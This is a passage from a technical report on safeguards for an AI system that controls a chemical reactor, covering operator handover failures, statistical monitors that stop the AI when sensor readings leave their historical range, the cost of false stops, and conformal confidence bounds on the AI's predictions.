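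No driver could have reacted in time to a warning of 0.2 seconds. The design relied entirely on the operator to notice the danger, after many trips on which the car had needed little help. A warning at the first detection would have given her 5.6 seconds, enough for some of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment but not for the slowest. Warning at every first detection would also have set off alarms for many harmless objects.

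Air France Flight 447 shows that a handover can fail even when it comes with a clear signal. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. According to the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. All 228 people on board died when it hit the Atlantic, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

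The pilots never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the system to accept as valid. It came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The two co-pilots in the cockpit at the start had received no training in manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The pilots would have been safe if they had kept the aircraft's usual attitude and engine power for about a minute, until the readings recovered. Instead they had to interpret contradictory instruments, in the dark and without practice. An automatic stop on the reactor could create the same difficulty. If it disengages the AI system because of a faulty thermometer, the operator has to take over with the same faulty thermometer. The display should therefore identify the suspect reading and show a setting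 that is safe to hold, instead of only reporting that the AI system has stopped.

The two accidents are evidence about people who take over from automation, but neither happened in an AI-run plant, and they can't be used to estimate how often plant operators would fail. The Tempe car used machine learning to perceive its surroundings, but its operator had seconds to intervene, while a reactor operator usually has minutes. The Airbus had a conventional autopilot.

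### Keeping the operator able to intervene

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. If each operator of the reactor chose the setpoints for half an hour per shift, with three shifts a day, the AI system would be off for 6.25 per cent of the time. Assuming people achieve 3 per cent less yield than the AI system, production would fall by about 0.2 per cent. Each of the five operators would get about 110 hours of practice a year. The validator and the safety trip should stay on during these periods, because operators who are out of practice can make dangerous mistakes too.

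Temporarily returning a task to operators can also improve how well they monitor the automation afterwards. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) gave some participants in a flight simulation manual control of an automated task for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. This is the most direct evidence for any of the countermeasures here, although it comes from a laboratory and covers minutes rather than years. Half an hour of manual control on a quiet day also gives an operator no experience of emergencies.

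Simulator drills can provide that experience. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to teach a process's basic behavior, but people can learn fast and accurate reactions only on a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training general strategies with events that the trainer knows but the trainee does not. On the reactor, one drill could start with a thermometer that reads 5 °C too low and another with a slowly fouling jacket. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

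Artificial failures should also be kept to drills. Bainbridge warned against raising a computer's failure rate just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Under direct control, an inserted error would also change the real coolant temperature, since there is no approval step where an operator could reject it first.

Attention monitoring uses cameras or activity logs to check whether the operator is still following the process. Uber had cameras in its cars, but recordings cannot alert anyone unless someone reviews them. Even a live camera can measure only where operators look, and in the life-support simulation, looking in the right place did not guarantee that they noticed an error.

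The second Torino analysis tried a different method, a statistical model that predicted from process data, alarms and participants' actions whether they would fail to control the upset. In the alarm-flood scenario it was 95.8 per cent accurate, and it often predicted failures well in advance. Failures were common in that scenario, which makes prediction easier. If only one real upset in 100 ended in failure, and the model were right 95.8 per cent of the time for failures and successes alike, fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct:

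0.01 × 0.958 / (0.01 × 0.958 + 0.99 × 0.042) ≈ 0.19

A plant could also use the experimenters' method and occasionally ask the operator to predict the reactor temperature ten minutes ahead. A wrong answer would reveal a loss of awareness that a camera might miss. But the questions would interrupt other work, and the Torino researchers used them to measure awareness rather than restore it.

Earlier warnings give a slow or distracted operator more time. In the example of the fouled cooling jacket, an alert when the valve is 85 per cent open would come 7.5 hours before the cooling reaches its maximum. The plant could grade its warnings, with a notice at 75 per cent, an audible alert at 85 and a call to a second person at 95. Operators have to be able to tell the grades apart easily. In the observations by Amazu and colleagues, participants without prioritised alarms reacted more slowly and tried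 out alarms to find the critical one. The third upset overwhelmed even participants who had prioritised alarms. Adding a warning for every deviation would therefore do harm.

Amazu and colleagues also report that one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window on the screen, because both buttons were blue. On the reactor, this mistake would cause an unnecessary shutdown, which has its own hazards.

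The most thorough remedy is to give the operator a continuing part in the decisions. The AI system could analyse the batch and predict temperatures while the operator chooses the setpoint. The results of Onnasch and colleagues suggest that this should preserve more of the operator's awareness than a finished recommendation would. However, involving the operator in this way also brings back the workload that led Google and Swissgrid to abandon approval. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer support made performance worse because operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. For the reactor, it might work for the operator to set the permitted temperature range and the rate of production every two hours, and for the AI system to choose setpoints within them. Twelve decisions a day are manageable, and each requires the operator to look at the state of the process.

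None of this helps against failures that develop within seconds. Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response to such failures necessary, whatever it costs. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

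## Automatic stopping when inputs leave the historical range

A monitor can compare current sensor readings with the historical range and withdraw the AI system's control when the readings lie too far outside it. The fallback controller then takes over, so the stop does not rely on an operator to notice that something is wrong.

### Why a model is reliable only near its data

A learned model reproduces relations from its training data. Between known cases, the data on either side keep its errors small, but nothing limits its errors outside the range of those data. Suppose the reaction heat in the imaginary reactor doubles with every 10 °C rise, and a simple model fits a straight line through measurements at 150 and 160 °C.

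| Temperature | True heat (150 °C = 1) | Straight line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 °C | 1.41 | 1.5 | 6 per cent too high |
| 165 °C | 2.83 | 2.5 | 12 per cent too low |
| 175 °C | 5.66 | 3.5 | 38 per cent too low |

The line is nearly right within the measured range. At 175 °C, where the safety trip acts, it underestimates the heat so much that an AI system using it would provide far too little cooling. A neural network would fit the curve between 150 and 160 °C better than a line, but it could be just as wrong at 175 °C.

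*Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Dinh and Bao, 2023) treats the training data as the evidence for each prediction. The monitor it describes rejects a prediction if nothing in the training data is close enough to the current case, even if the prediction is correct.

### Single sensors and combinations of sensors

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest historical value of each sensor and stops the AI system when a reading falls outside that range. It catches large faults, such as a broken wire that makes a thermometer read 0 °C. But a single outlier in the historical data can make the range far too wide, so engineers often set the limits at a fixed number of standard deviations from the average instead.

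False alarms become more frequent as the number of sensors grows. If each of 50 sensors raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of normal readings, independently of the others, at least one raises a false alarm 4.9 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^50). *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, calculates this kind of overall false-alarm probability for five monitoring charts used together.

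A range check also tests each sensor separately, so it can miss an abnormal combination of readings. On the reactor, coolant flow rises when the coolant valve opens, and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.95. If the valve opening is 2 standard deviations above its average and the flow is 2 below, both values pass a limit of 3 standard deviations, even though a wide-open valve is delivering little coolant, perhaps because a pipe is blocked or a pump is failing.

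The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of current readings, μ their historical averages and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances. For two sensors, with readings z₁ and z₂ in standard deviations from the average and correlation ρ, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρ · z₁ · z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For readings of +2 and −2, D² is (4 + 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 160. For +2 and +2, it is (4 − 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 4.1. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 99.9 per cent of pairs have a D² below 13.8. The monitor therefore stops the AI system in the first case and lets it continue in the second, although all four values are equally far from their averages.

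Hotelling's T² is the same quantity with averages and covariances estimated from a sample. The threshold has to allow for errors in these estimates, so with only 20 historical readings it would be 23.0 instead of 13.8. With thousands of readings, the difference is negligible.

When a plant has dozens of sensors that largely move together, estimating Σ⁻¹ becomes unreliable. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the readings to a few common patterns. For the valve and the flow, the main pattern is that both rise and fall together, which accounts for 97.5 per cent of their variation. The monitor then calculates two numbers:

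T² = t Λ⁻¹ tᵀ

Q = the sum of the squared residuals

Here t describes how strongly each retained pattern is present, and Λ contains the patterns' normal variances. The residuals are what remains of the readings after subtracting these patterns. T² is high when a retained pattern is unusually strong, and Q is high when the readings do not fit these patterns.

| Valve and flow | T² (99.9 per cent limit 10.8) | Q (99.9 per cent limit 0.54) |
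|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 | 4.1 | 0 |
| +2 and −2 | 0 | 8 |
| +5 and +5 | 25.6 | 0 |

A monitor that uses only one of these numbers would miss either the second or the third case, so *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using both together.

*OperAItor*, the framework of AI agents for chemical faults, uses both numbers to decide when its agents should act. Its PCA model takes in 42 values and was fitted to 3,040 samples of simulated normal operation, about 25 hours. The limit for each number is the theoretical 99th percentile or the 99th percentile of the samples, whichever is larger. The sample percentile is a safeguard in case the data do not follow a normal distribution. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) found such departures with nonlinear alternatives to PCA and concluded that these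 methods need limits that assume no particular distribution. Such limits require a lot of data. About 30 of the 3,040 samples lie above the 99th percentile, but a stricter limit at the 99.9th would depend on only three.

### Distance to the nearest known state

T² measures the distance from a single average, which is misleading if a plant has several normal states. Suppose the reactor makes one product at 145 °C and another at 158 °C, spending equal time on each. The average is 151.5 °C, so T² is lowest there, indicating the most normal state, even though the reactor only passes through that temperature. A nearest-neighbour check avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest historical reading. Density scores are similar but reflect how many historical readings lie nearby.

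The monitor by Chen and colleagues calculates a reliability score

L = exp(−2D)

where D is a scaled distance to the nearest training sample. L is 1 at the sample itself and falls towards 0 with distance. Engineers set the scale by choosing, for each input, the distance at which L should have fallen to 0.2. If they choose 2 °C, a reading 1 °C from the nearest sample scores about 0.45, just below the limit of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used.

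The monitor's tests used simulations of an experimental nuclear reactor in which one of two coolant pumps loses speed. A neural network had to predict the peak temperature inside the fuel, which sensors normally cannot measure, to within 10 °C. In the first test, the pump slowed by amounts that the training data covered. In the second, it slowed much further and sometimes stopped.

| Predictions | Familiar pump failures | Unseen pump failures |
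|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Correct but refused | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong and refused | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Wrong but accepted | 635 | 400 |

The monitor rejected 87 per cent of the wrong predictions in the familiar cases and 90 per cent in the unseen ones. However, it also rejected 35.5 per cent of the correct predictions in the unseen cases, compared with 6.3 per cent in the familiar ones. More than half of the predictions it rejected in the unseen cases were correct.

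The neural network was wrong only slightly more often in the unseen cases (27 against 24 per cent). This is weak evidence about better models, because Chen and colleagues deliberately used a poor one so that the monitor would have errors to detect. But it shows that an unfamiliar input need not lead to a wrong output.

The choice of distance determines which errors the monitor makes. On the tuning data, the setting that rejected every wrong prediction also rejected 10.5 per cent of the correct ones. When the monitor was set to accept every correct prediction, 11.6 per cent of the predictions it accepted were wrong.

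Chen and colleagues used only three variables, and distances become less informative as the number of variables grows. If a monitor only distinguished high from low values of 50 measurements, there would be 2^50 combinations, or more than a million billion. Ten years of readings at five-minute intervals would cover about a million of them at most. Real measurements move together, so far fewer combinations occur, but almost any new reading will still differ from all earlier ones in some irrelevant way. Engineers can reduce the problem by measuring distances between PCA patterns instead of raw readings.

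### Slow drift

A sensor that drifts slowly may never produce a reading that looks unusual by itself. The production process can also change, which CISA and its partners list as a separate risk because it can make an AI model less accurate over time.

To detect small, lasting shifts, a monitor can add up deviations instead of judging each one alone. The CUSUM chart (for cumulative sum) does this with

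S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k cancels ordinary fluctuations, so S stays near zero until the readings are persistently high. A second sum watches for persistently low readings. Suppose the reactor's coolant thermometer starts to read half a standard deviation too high, and the monitor uses k = 0.25 and h = 12.

| Check, every 5 minutes | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
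|---|---|---|
| One reading more than 3 standard deviations too high | 2.6 days | 13 hours |
| CUSUM | 20 days | 3.7 hours |

The CUSUM chart is better on both measures. These times come from a standard approximation that treats successive readings as independent. In a real plant, a high reading usually follows another, which causes more false alarms, so engineers would have to raise h.

The EWMA chart works similarly, using an average that gives recent readings more weight. According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), these traditional charts work well for a few measurements but poorly for very many. A plant can apply them to a few important sensors, or to T² and Q.

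The historical averages must stay fixed during such a comparison. If the monitor recalculated them every week, a thermometer that drifted by a tenth of a standard deviation a week would always look normal, although after a year it would be off by about five standard deviations.

### Detection in simulated and real plants

Many published results come from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark since 1993. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detection methods on this simulation and on data from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.859 on the simulation and 0.532 on the real plant. No method scored above 0.718 on any of the three real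 data sets.

Hartung and colleagues attribute the gap to the way faults develop. Most faults in the simulation start as a sudden step and persist, whereas those in the real plant built up gradually. The real plant's sensors were also 5 to 20 times noisier, and its controllers compensated for part of each fault. The simulation may also be too easy, since an earlier study found that even an untrained neural network could score above 0.93 on it.

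Even a score of 0.532 may make the detectors look better than they are. In one of the real data sets, 41 per cent of the test readings were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every reading would have an ordinary F1 score of 0.58. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Hartung and colleagues used a variant of F1 for time series. On a reactor where one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a much higher proportion of the same detectors' alarms would be false.

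Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, fixed the false-alarm rate in advance at 0.1 per cent and added artificial disturbances, such as a drifting sensor, to recorded data from the Tennessee Eastman simulation and from a real test plant that circulates liquid sodium. On the real plant, the best of the classical methods, which included T² and PCA, flagged nearly all the disturbed readings in seven of nine kinds of disturbance. The better of two neural networks never flagged more than 12 per cent. On the simulation, the neural networks had flagged 79 per cent or more for three kinds.

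Hartung and colleagues found, in contrast, that the best neural networks outperformed the best classical methods, with an average F1 score of 0.624 against 0.562. The studies used different faults, plants and measures, so neither result is enough to decide which type of detector a chemical plant should choose. Blakely also tested his detectors on a period included in their training data, so his results do not show how well they would work months later.

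Both studies give plants reason not to rely on detection rates from a simulator. A plant can instead run the monitor for three months without connecting it to the automatic stop. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the reactor's monitor should raise about 26 false alarms in that time, enough for a rough check of the rate. To estimate how many faults the monitor catches, engineers can add artificial faults to recorded data, as Blakely did. Plants without their own fault data can now use public collections. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) describes one that includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

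### Faults that look normal

A sensor can get stuck at a plausible value. If the reactor's flow meter sticks at its average, D² for the valve and the flow is z₁² / 0.0975, where z₁ is the valve's distance from its own average in standard deviations. D² then exceeds 13.8 only when the valve is more than 1.16 standard deviations from its average. On a day when the valve moves little, that may not happen, and the check will miss the fault.

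Some detectors are especially bad at finding stuck sensors. One method Blakely tested measures how fast readings change, and it rated sensors frozen at an extreme value as less suspicious than healthy ones. Methods that compare levels found the same sensors easily. A plant should therefore combine different types of check. It can also test for readings that are too steady, because a working thermometer's readings always fluctuate a little.

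Detectors can also miss old data. The ten detectors for which Blakely gives detection rates flagged almost none of the readings repeated from an earlier period, because each had been normal when the plant first recorded it. If a faulty connection delivers stale data to the reactor's monitor, checking the time stamps is more likely to reveal it than any distance formula.

Automatic control can also hide a fault, as in the example of the fouled cooling jacket. Hartung and colleagues conclude that a monitor must include valve positions and other controller outputs, because such faults often show there first. *OperAItor* includes controller outputs for the same reason.

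Input checks also miss a changed relation between cause and effect. If a new batch of raw material gives off 20 per cent more heat, every reading may look normal at the moment when the AI system proposes a setpoint. Only the result will differ. To notice this, the monitor has to compare the temperature that the AI system predicted with the temperature five minutes later:

r = T(measured) − T(predicted)

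A CUSUM chart of r would reveal a persistent error. A prediction interval, a range that should contain the measured value with a stated probability, can show when a single r is too large. Both methods detect the change only after at least one wrong setpoint has taken effect.

### Familiar states and safe states

The historical range covers what a plant has done before, and some of that may have been dangerous. Suppose a faulty thermometer let the reactor run at 163 °C for two weeks last year. If those weeks remain in the data, 163 °C will fall within the historical range. Engineers therefore have to remove periods of bad operation from the data, and the plant still needs fixed safety limits that do not depend on that data.

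New states can also be harmless. An unusually cold winter may make the coolant colder than any in the data, and cleaning the cooling jacket improves the relation between flow and temperature. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one operating mode of a plant may not work in another. Hartung and colleagues report that some behaviour in their distillation plant looked abnormal to an outsider but was normal and expected.

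Blakely trained his detectors on the full record of the sodium plant, including the rare periods of change. Training only on steady operation would have taught them to flag every change, but using the full record made them somewhat less sensitive. Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries gives an example of an AI system that detects early signs of abnormality, for which it similarly requires thorough data on normal operation but not data from abnormal states.

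After a false stop, engineers may want to add the new state to the historical data so that it does not trigger another stop. They should first find out why the state was new. Otherwise, repeated additions could widen the range until the monitor no longer detects a drifting sensor or a failing pump.

### The cost of false stops

If the reactor's monitor wrongly rejects 1 per cent of normal readings, 288 proposals a day lead to 2.9 false stops. Because dangerous cases are so rare, false stops also far outnumber correct ones. With p again as the share of dangerous cases, d the share of them that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, the proportion of stops that are false is

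(1 − p) · f / ((1 − p) · f + p · d)

With p = 0.0001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.01, 99.1 per cent of stops would be false, so an operator who assumed that every stop was false would almost always be right. In a year, the monitor would stop the AI system about 1,050 times unnecessarily and 10 times correctly.

The re-entry conditions in the earlier example prevent the AI system from controlling the process for at least two hours after a stop. It would then run for 8.3 hours on average before the next false stop, so it would be off for about a fifth of the time. After each stop, an operator also has to take over, with the difficulties described above, and find the cause.

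For half of all stops to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, or one false stop every five weeks. A limit loose enough to achieve this would probably catch far fewer than 95 per cent of dangerous cases. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes finding more anomalies and raising fewer false alarms as conflicting aims.

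The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor checks. Blakely calculates that a detector that decides every 30 seconds produces about three false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and 29 at 1 per cent. He leaves each plant to decide how many its control room can handle. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, which can lead to further mistakes.

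### Fewer and milder stops

A persistence rule stops the AI system only after several suspicious readings in a row. False alarms tend to last from one reading to the next, which limits the benefit. If 1 in 100 readings is a false alarm and each alarm has an even chance of continuing to the next reading, requiring three in a row would still give the reactor a false stop about every three days, an eighth as many as without the rule. If false alarms were independent, the rate would fall to 1 in a million readings, or about one false stop in ten years.

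The rule also causes a delay, because waiting for two more readings at five-minute intervals takes ten minutes. If the reactor heats up by 2 °C a minute, it goes from 158 °C to the safety trip in less than nine minutes. The monitor should therefore take readings every few seconds and skip the waiting period when a reading is extreme.

Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting the AI system prevent rapid switching. If the monitor withdrew control at a T² of 13.8 and returned it just below that value, ordinary fluctuations could turn the system on and off repeatedly. The plant could instead require T² to stay below 9.2 (the 99 per cent limit for two sensors) for half an hour before re-entry can begin.

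Many unusual readings do not justify a full stop, so the reactor's monitor could use a graded response, shown here for the valve and the flow. The last row again assumes that each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing.

| Trigger | Response | False triggers on normal readings |
|---|---|---|
| T² above 9.2 | the AI system may change the setpoint by at most 0.5 °C at a time | 2.9 a day |
| T² above 13.8 | its proposals need the operator's approval | one every 3.5 days |
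| T² above 13.8 three times in a row, or above 50 once | automatic stop | about one every 4 weeks |

With this arrangement, most false alarms only slow the AI system down. But the milder responses must themselves be safe. As with the transfer to the fallback controller, the 0.5 °C limit should apply only to steps that reduce cooling.

### Users who give up automatic control

Insulin pumps provide evidence of how people react to frequent automatic stops. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor measures the glucose level of a person with diabetes and an algorithm adjusts the insulin. The pump leaves automatic mode when, for example, the sensor has expired or needs calibration, and the user must then manage the insulin by hand.

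According to the review *Closed-loop systems*, 33 per cent of adults had stopped using an early system, the Medtronic 670G, after 12 months, and 30 per cent of children had stopped after 6 months. The main reasons included sensor error alerts, too many alarms and the work of calibrating the sensor. In a study of children and adolescents, *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, automatic mode ended 8.4 times a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 times a week by the third month. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the imaginary reactor would have 20 false stops a week.

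Some users kept the system but used it less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children, ten of whom stopped using it altogether. The average time in automatic mode fell from 78 per cent after four weeks to 63 per cent after six months.

Later systems interrupt their users less. In the trial *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, automatic mode ended 1.2 times a week and was active more than 94 per cent of the time. Some of these exits happened only after the system reached the time limit for an intermediate state called Safe Basal, a graded response like the one suggested for the reactor. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* reports 0.1 exits a day with a newer sensor that needs no calibration. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that,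 in everyday use, typical users of several later systems keep automatic control on more than 80 per cent of the time.

Fewer stops plausibly led to more use, but these studies cannot prove it. The manufacturers improved the sensors and algorithms at the same time, and people in trials may be more persistent than others. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* also lists reasons for giving up that are unrelated to stops, such as cost, discomfort and disappointing results. Alarms can put people off glucose sensors even when these are not part of a closed-loop system. In *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring*, seven of the 25 children who gave up such sensors did so because of excessive alarms.

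A false stop can also cause direct harm. The case report *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* describes how pressure on a sensor can make glucose appear too low. The system then suspends insulin, and the child's glucose rises too high. On the reactor, a thermometer that reads too high could trigger a stop and cause hazardous overcooling.

Unlike plant operators, patients wear the device day and night and can decide for themselves to stop using it. But an operator tired of false stops might bypass the monitor and leave the AI system in control, which is more dangerous than a patient giving up automatic mode and managing insulin by hand. The plant should therefore allow the AI system to control the process only while the monitor is working, and require an engineer's approval for any change to the monitor's thresholds.

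## Confidence bounds on the AI system's own outputs

Even a familiar input can lead to an output too uncertain to act on, so a plant can also test each output. The AI system predicts what a proposed action would do and how far off the prediction may be, and the action goes ahead only if a pessimistic estimate is within the limit. The data-centre system that Gamble and Gao described removed low-confidence actions in this way.

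### The acceptance rule

Suppose the AI system on the imaginary reactor predicts the highest temperature that a new coolant setpoint would cause. If the prediction is μ and its error has a standard deviation σ, the system may use the setpoint only if

μ + z · σ ≤ 160 °C

The left-hand side is the upper confidence bound, and the factor z sets how often the true temperature may exceed it. For a 99 per cent bound, z is 2.33, and the reactor temperature should exceed the bound in one case in a hundred. If the prediction is 156 °C with a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, the bound is 161.8 °C and the rule rejects the setpoint. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, the bound is 158.3 °C and the same prediction passes. A more precise model therefore allows the plant to run hotter. The highest prediction that passes is 154.2 °C with the larger standard deviation and 157.7 °C with the smaller one.

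A 99 per cent bound is too weak for this reactor. The most profitable setpoints are those whose bound is exactly 160 °C, and if the AI system always chose them, 1 per cent of its 288 daily proposals, or nearly three a day, would take the reactor over the limit. A 99.99 per cent bound (z = 3.72) would reduce this to 10.5 a year, the rate already assumed for the reactor. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, the stricter bound would lower the highest acceptable prediction by 1.4 °C, to 156.3 °C.

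These values of z are valid only if the errors follow a normal distribution. If large errors are more common, the stricter bound is affected most. For example, errors with the same standard deviation might instead follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. They would then exceed the 99 per cent bound in 1.5 per cent of cases, which is tolerable, but the 99.99 per cent bound in 0.31 per cent of cases, about thirty times as often as intended.

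Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, built this kind of rule into the controller of a simulated polymerisation reactor whose temperature had to stay within 2 °C of its setpoint. The controller began with data from a single run, such as one under a conventional controller, and learned from each further batch. After four batches, its temperature error was 83 per cent smaller than in the first run. When set to maximise production, it made 17 times as much product by the eighth iteration as in the first run. Both results were comparable to those of a controller that had the full equations of the process.

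The controller plans several steps ahead, which widens the bound because each prediction starts from the uncertain result of the one before. If every five-minute step on the imaginary reactor adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 °C and passes earlier errors on unchanged, the standard deviation after four steps is 2 °C. A reaction that speeds up with temperature amplifies earlier errors. If they grow by 20 per cent at each step, the standard deviation after four steps is 2.7 °C and the 99 per cent margin is 6.4 °C.

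### Estimating the uncertainty

A Gaussian process predicts the result of an action from the results of similar past actions. Tan and colleagues give its equations for a new case x as

μ(x) = kᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ Y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k

where Y contains the past results, k the similarity of the new case to each past case, K the similarities among the past cases and σₙ² the variance of the measurement noise. The term k(x, x) is the uncertainty without any data, and the second term subtracts what the past cases reveal. Suppose the only past case is a coolant setpoint of 118 °C, the uncertainty without data is 5 °C, the noise is negligible and similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²/32). The standard deviation is then 1.2 °C for a setpoint of 119 °C and 4.0 °C for one of 122 °C. The 99 per cent margin grows from 2.9 to 9.2 °C, so the rule becomes stricter by itself as the AI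 system moves away from its data. However, the 32 in the formula is an estimate of how smoothly the reactor responds. If the true response is more abrupt, the margins are too small.

An ensemble is a set of neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting values. If five networks predict 154, 155, 156, 157 and 158 °C, the standard deviation is 1.6 °C and the bound is 159.7 °C, which just passes. But networks trained on data from the same faulty thermometer will predict the same wrong temperature, so their bound will be narrow.

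Quantile regression trains a network to output the bound directly. Training penalises a temperature estimate 99 times as heavily for each degree it is too low as for each degree it is too high, which pushes the output towards the 99th percentile. The method does not assume a normal distribution, but the network has to learn the percentile from the few highest temperatures in the data.

None of these methods guarantees that the bound holds as often as intended. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Void Swelling Prediction* (2026), a paper on how radiation makes reactor materials swell, points out that a 90 per cent interval calculated from a model's internal variance may not contain 90 per cent of the true values.

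### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from the model's errors on data it was not trained on. The following procedure applies this to the reactor, with a permitted error rate α of 1 per cent.

1. Train the model on one part of the plant's records and set aside 199 other cases for calibration.
2. For each of these cases, calculate the error s = T(measured) − T(predicted).
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
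4. Calculate (1 − α)(n + 1) and round up. With n = 199, this is 0.99 × 200 = 198.
5. Use the 198th smallest error, q, as the margin, and accept a new setpoint only if its predicted temperature plus q is at most 160 °C.

If q is 3.1 °C, a prediction of 156 °C passes and one of 157 °C does not. The error is signed because only temperatures above the prediction are dangerous here.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case arises under the same conditions as the 199 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all 200 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds q only in place 199 or 200, and the chance of that is 2 in 200, or 1 per cent. The proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets out in this form, makes no assumption about the model or the distribution of the errors. According to *Theoretical Foundations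 of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly. A poor model gets a large margin. With q at 12 °C, the rule would refuse every prediction above 148 °C, which would make the AI system safe but useless.

The calculation assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as the statistical form of a stable, in-control process. Readings from a single plant fit this assumption poorly because each resembles the one before, and *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) raises the same problem for any single time series. If the 199 cases came from consecutive proposals, they would cover less than 17 hours and perhaps one batch of raw material, so engineers should draw them from many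 months instead.

Stricter bounds need more data. An error rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. The reactor would produce 9,999 cases in 35 days, but the margin would then equal the single largest error among them.

The basic method uses the same margin everywhere. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a variant that first divides each error by the model's own standard deviation. Suppose the 198th smallest of these ratios is 2.9. The reactor's rule then uses z = 2.9 instead of 2.33, because the model's standard deviations have proved too small. The variant keeps wider margins for uncertain cases but rescales all margins by the same factor. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) starts from quantile regression instead,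 on the grounds that intervals extending equally far on both sides of the prediction can be needlessly cautious.

Industrial use is recent. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (March 2025), a review, reported no known applications of conformal prediction in nuclear engineering. The void-swelling study appeared a year later. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that 90 per cent conformal intervals identified more than 80 per cent of out-of-control batches, substantially more than single predictions did. Wide intervals will also flag more good batches, so the detection rate alone does not show whether a plant would gain from using them.

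### A guarantee on average

The 1 per cent is an average over all cases. Suppose 95 per cent of the reactor's proposals come from steady running, where the temperature exceeds the bound 0.2 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent follow a change of raw material, where it exceeds the bound 16.2 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 1 per cent, so the guarantee holds, even though the bound fails for nearly one in six proposals that follow a change of raw material.

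According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), no method that predicts a number can give a guarantee for every individual input with finite intervals unless it makes further assumptions. Engineers can get a weaker guarantee, one for each group of cases, by calibrating each group separately. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026) describes this approach for models used in nuclear engineering. On the reactor, separate calibration would require at least 99 calibration cases after changes of raw material, and engineers would have to know in advance which groups matter.

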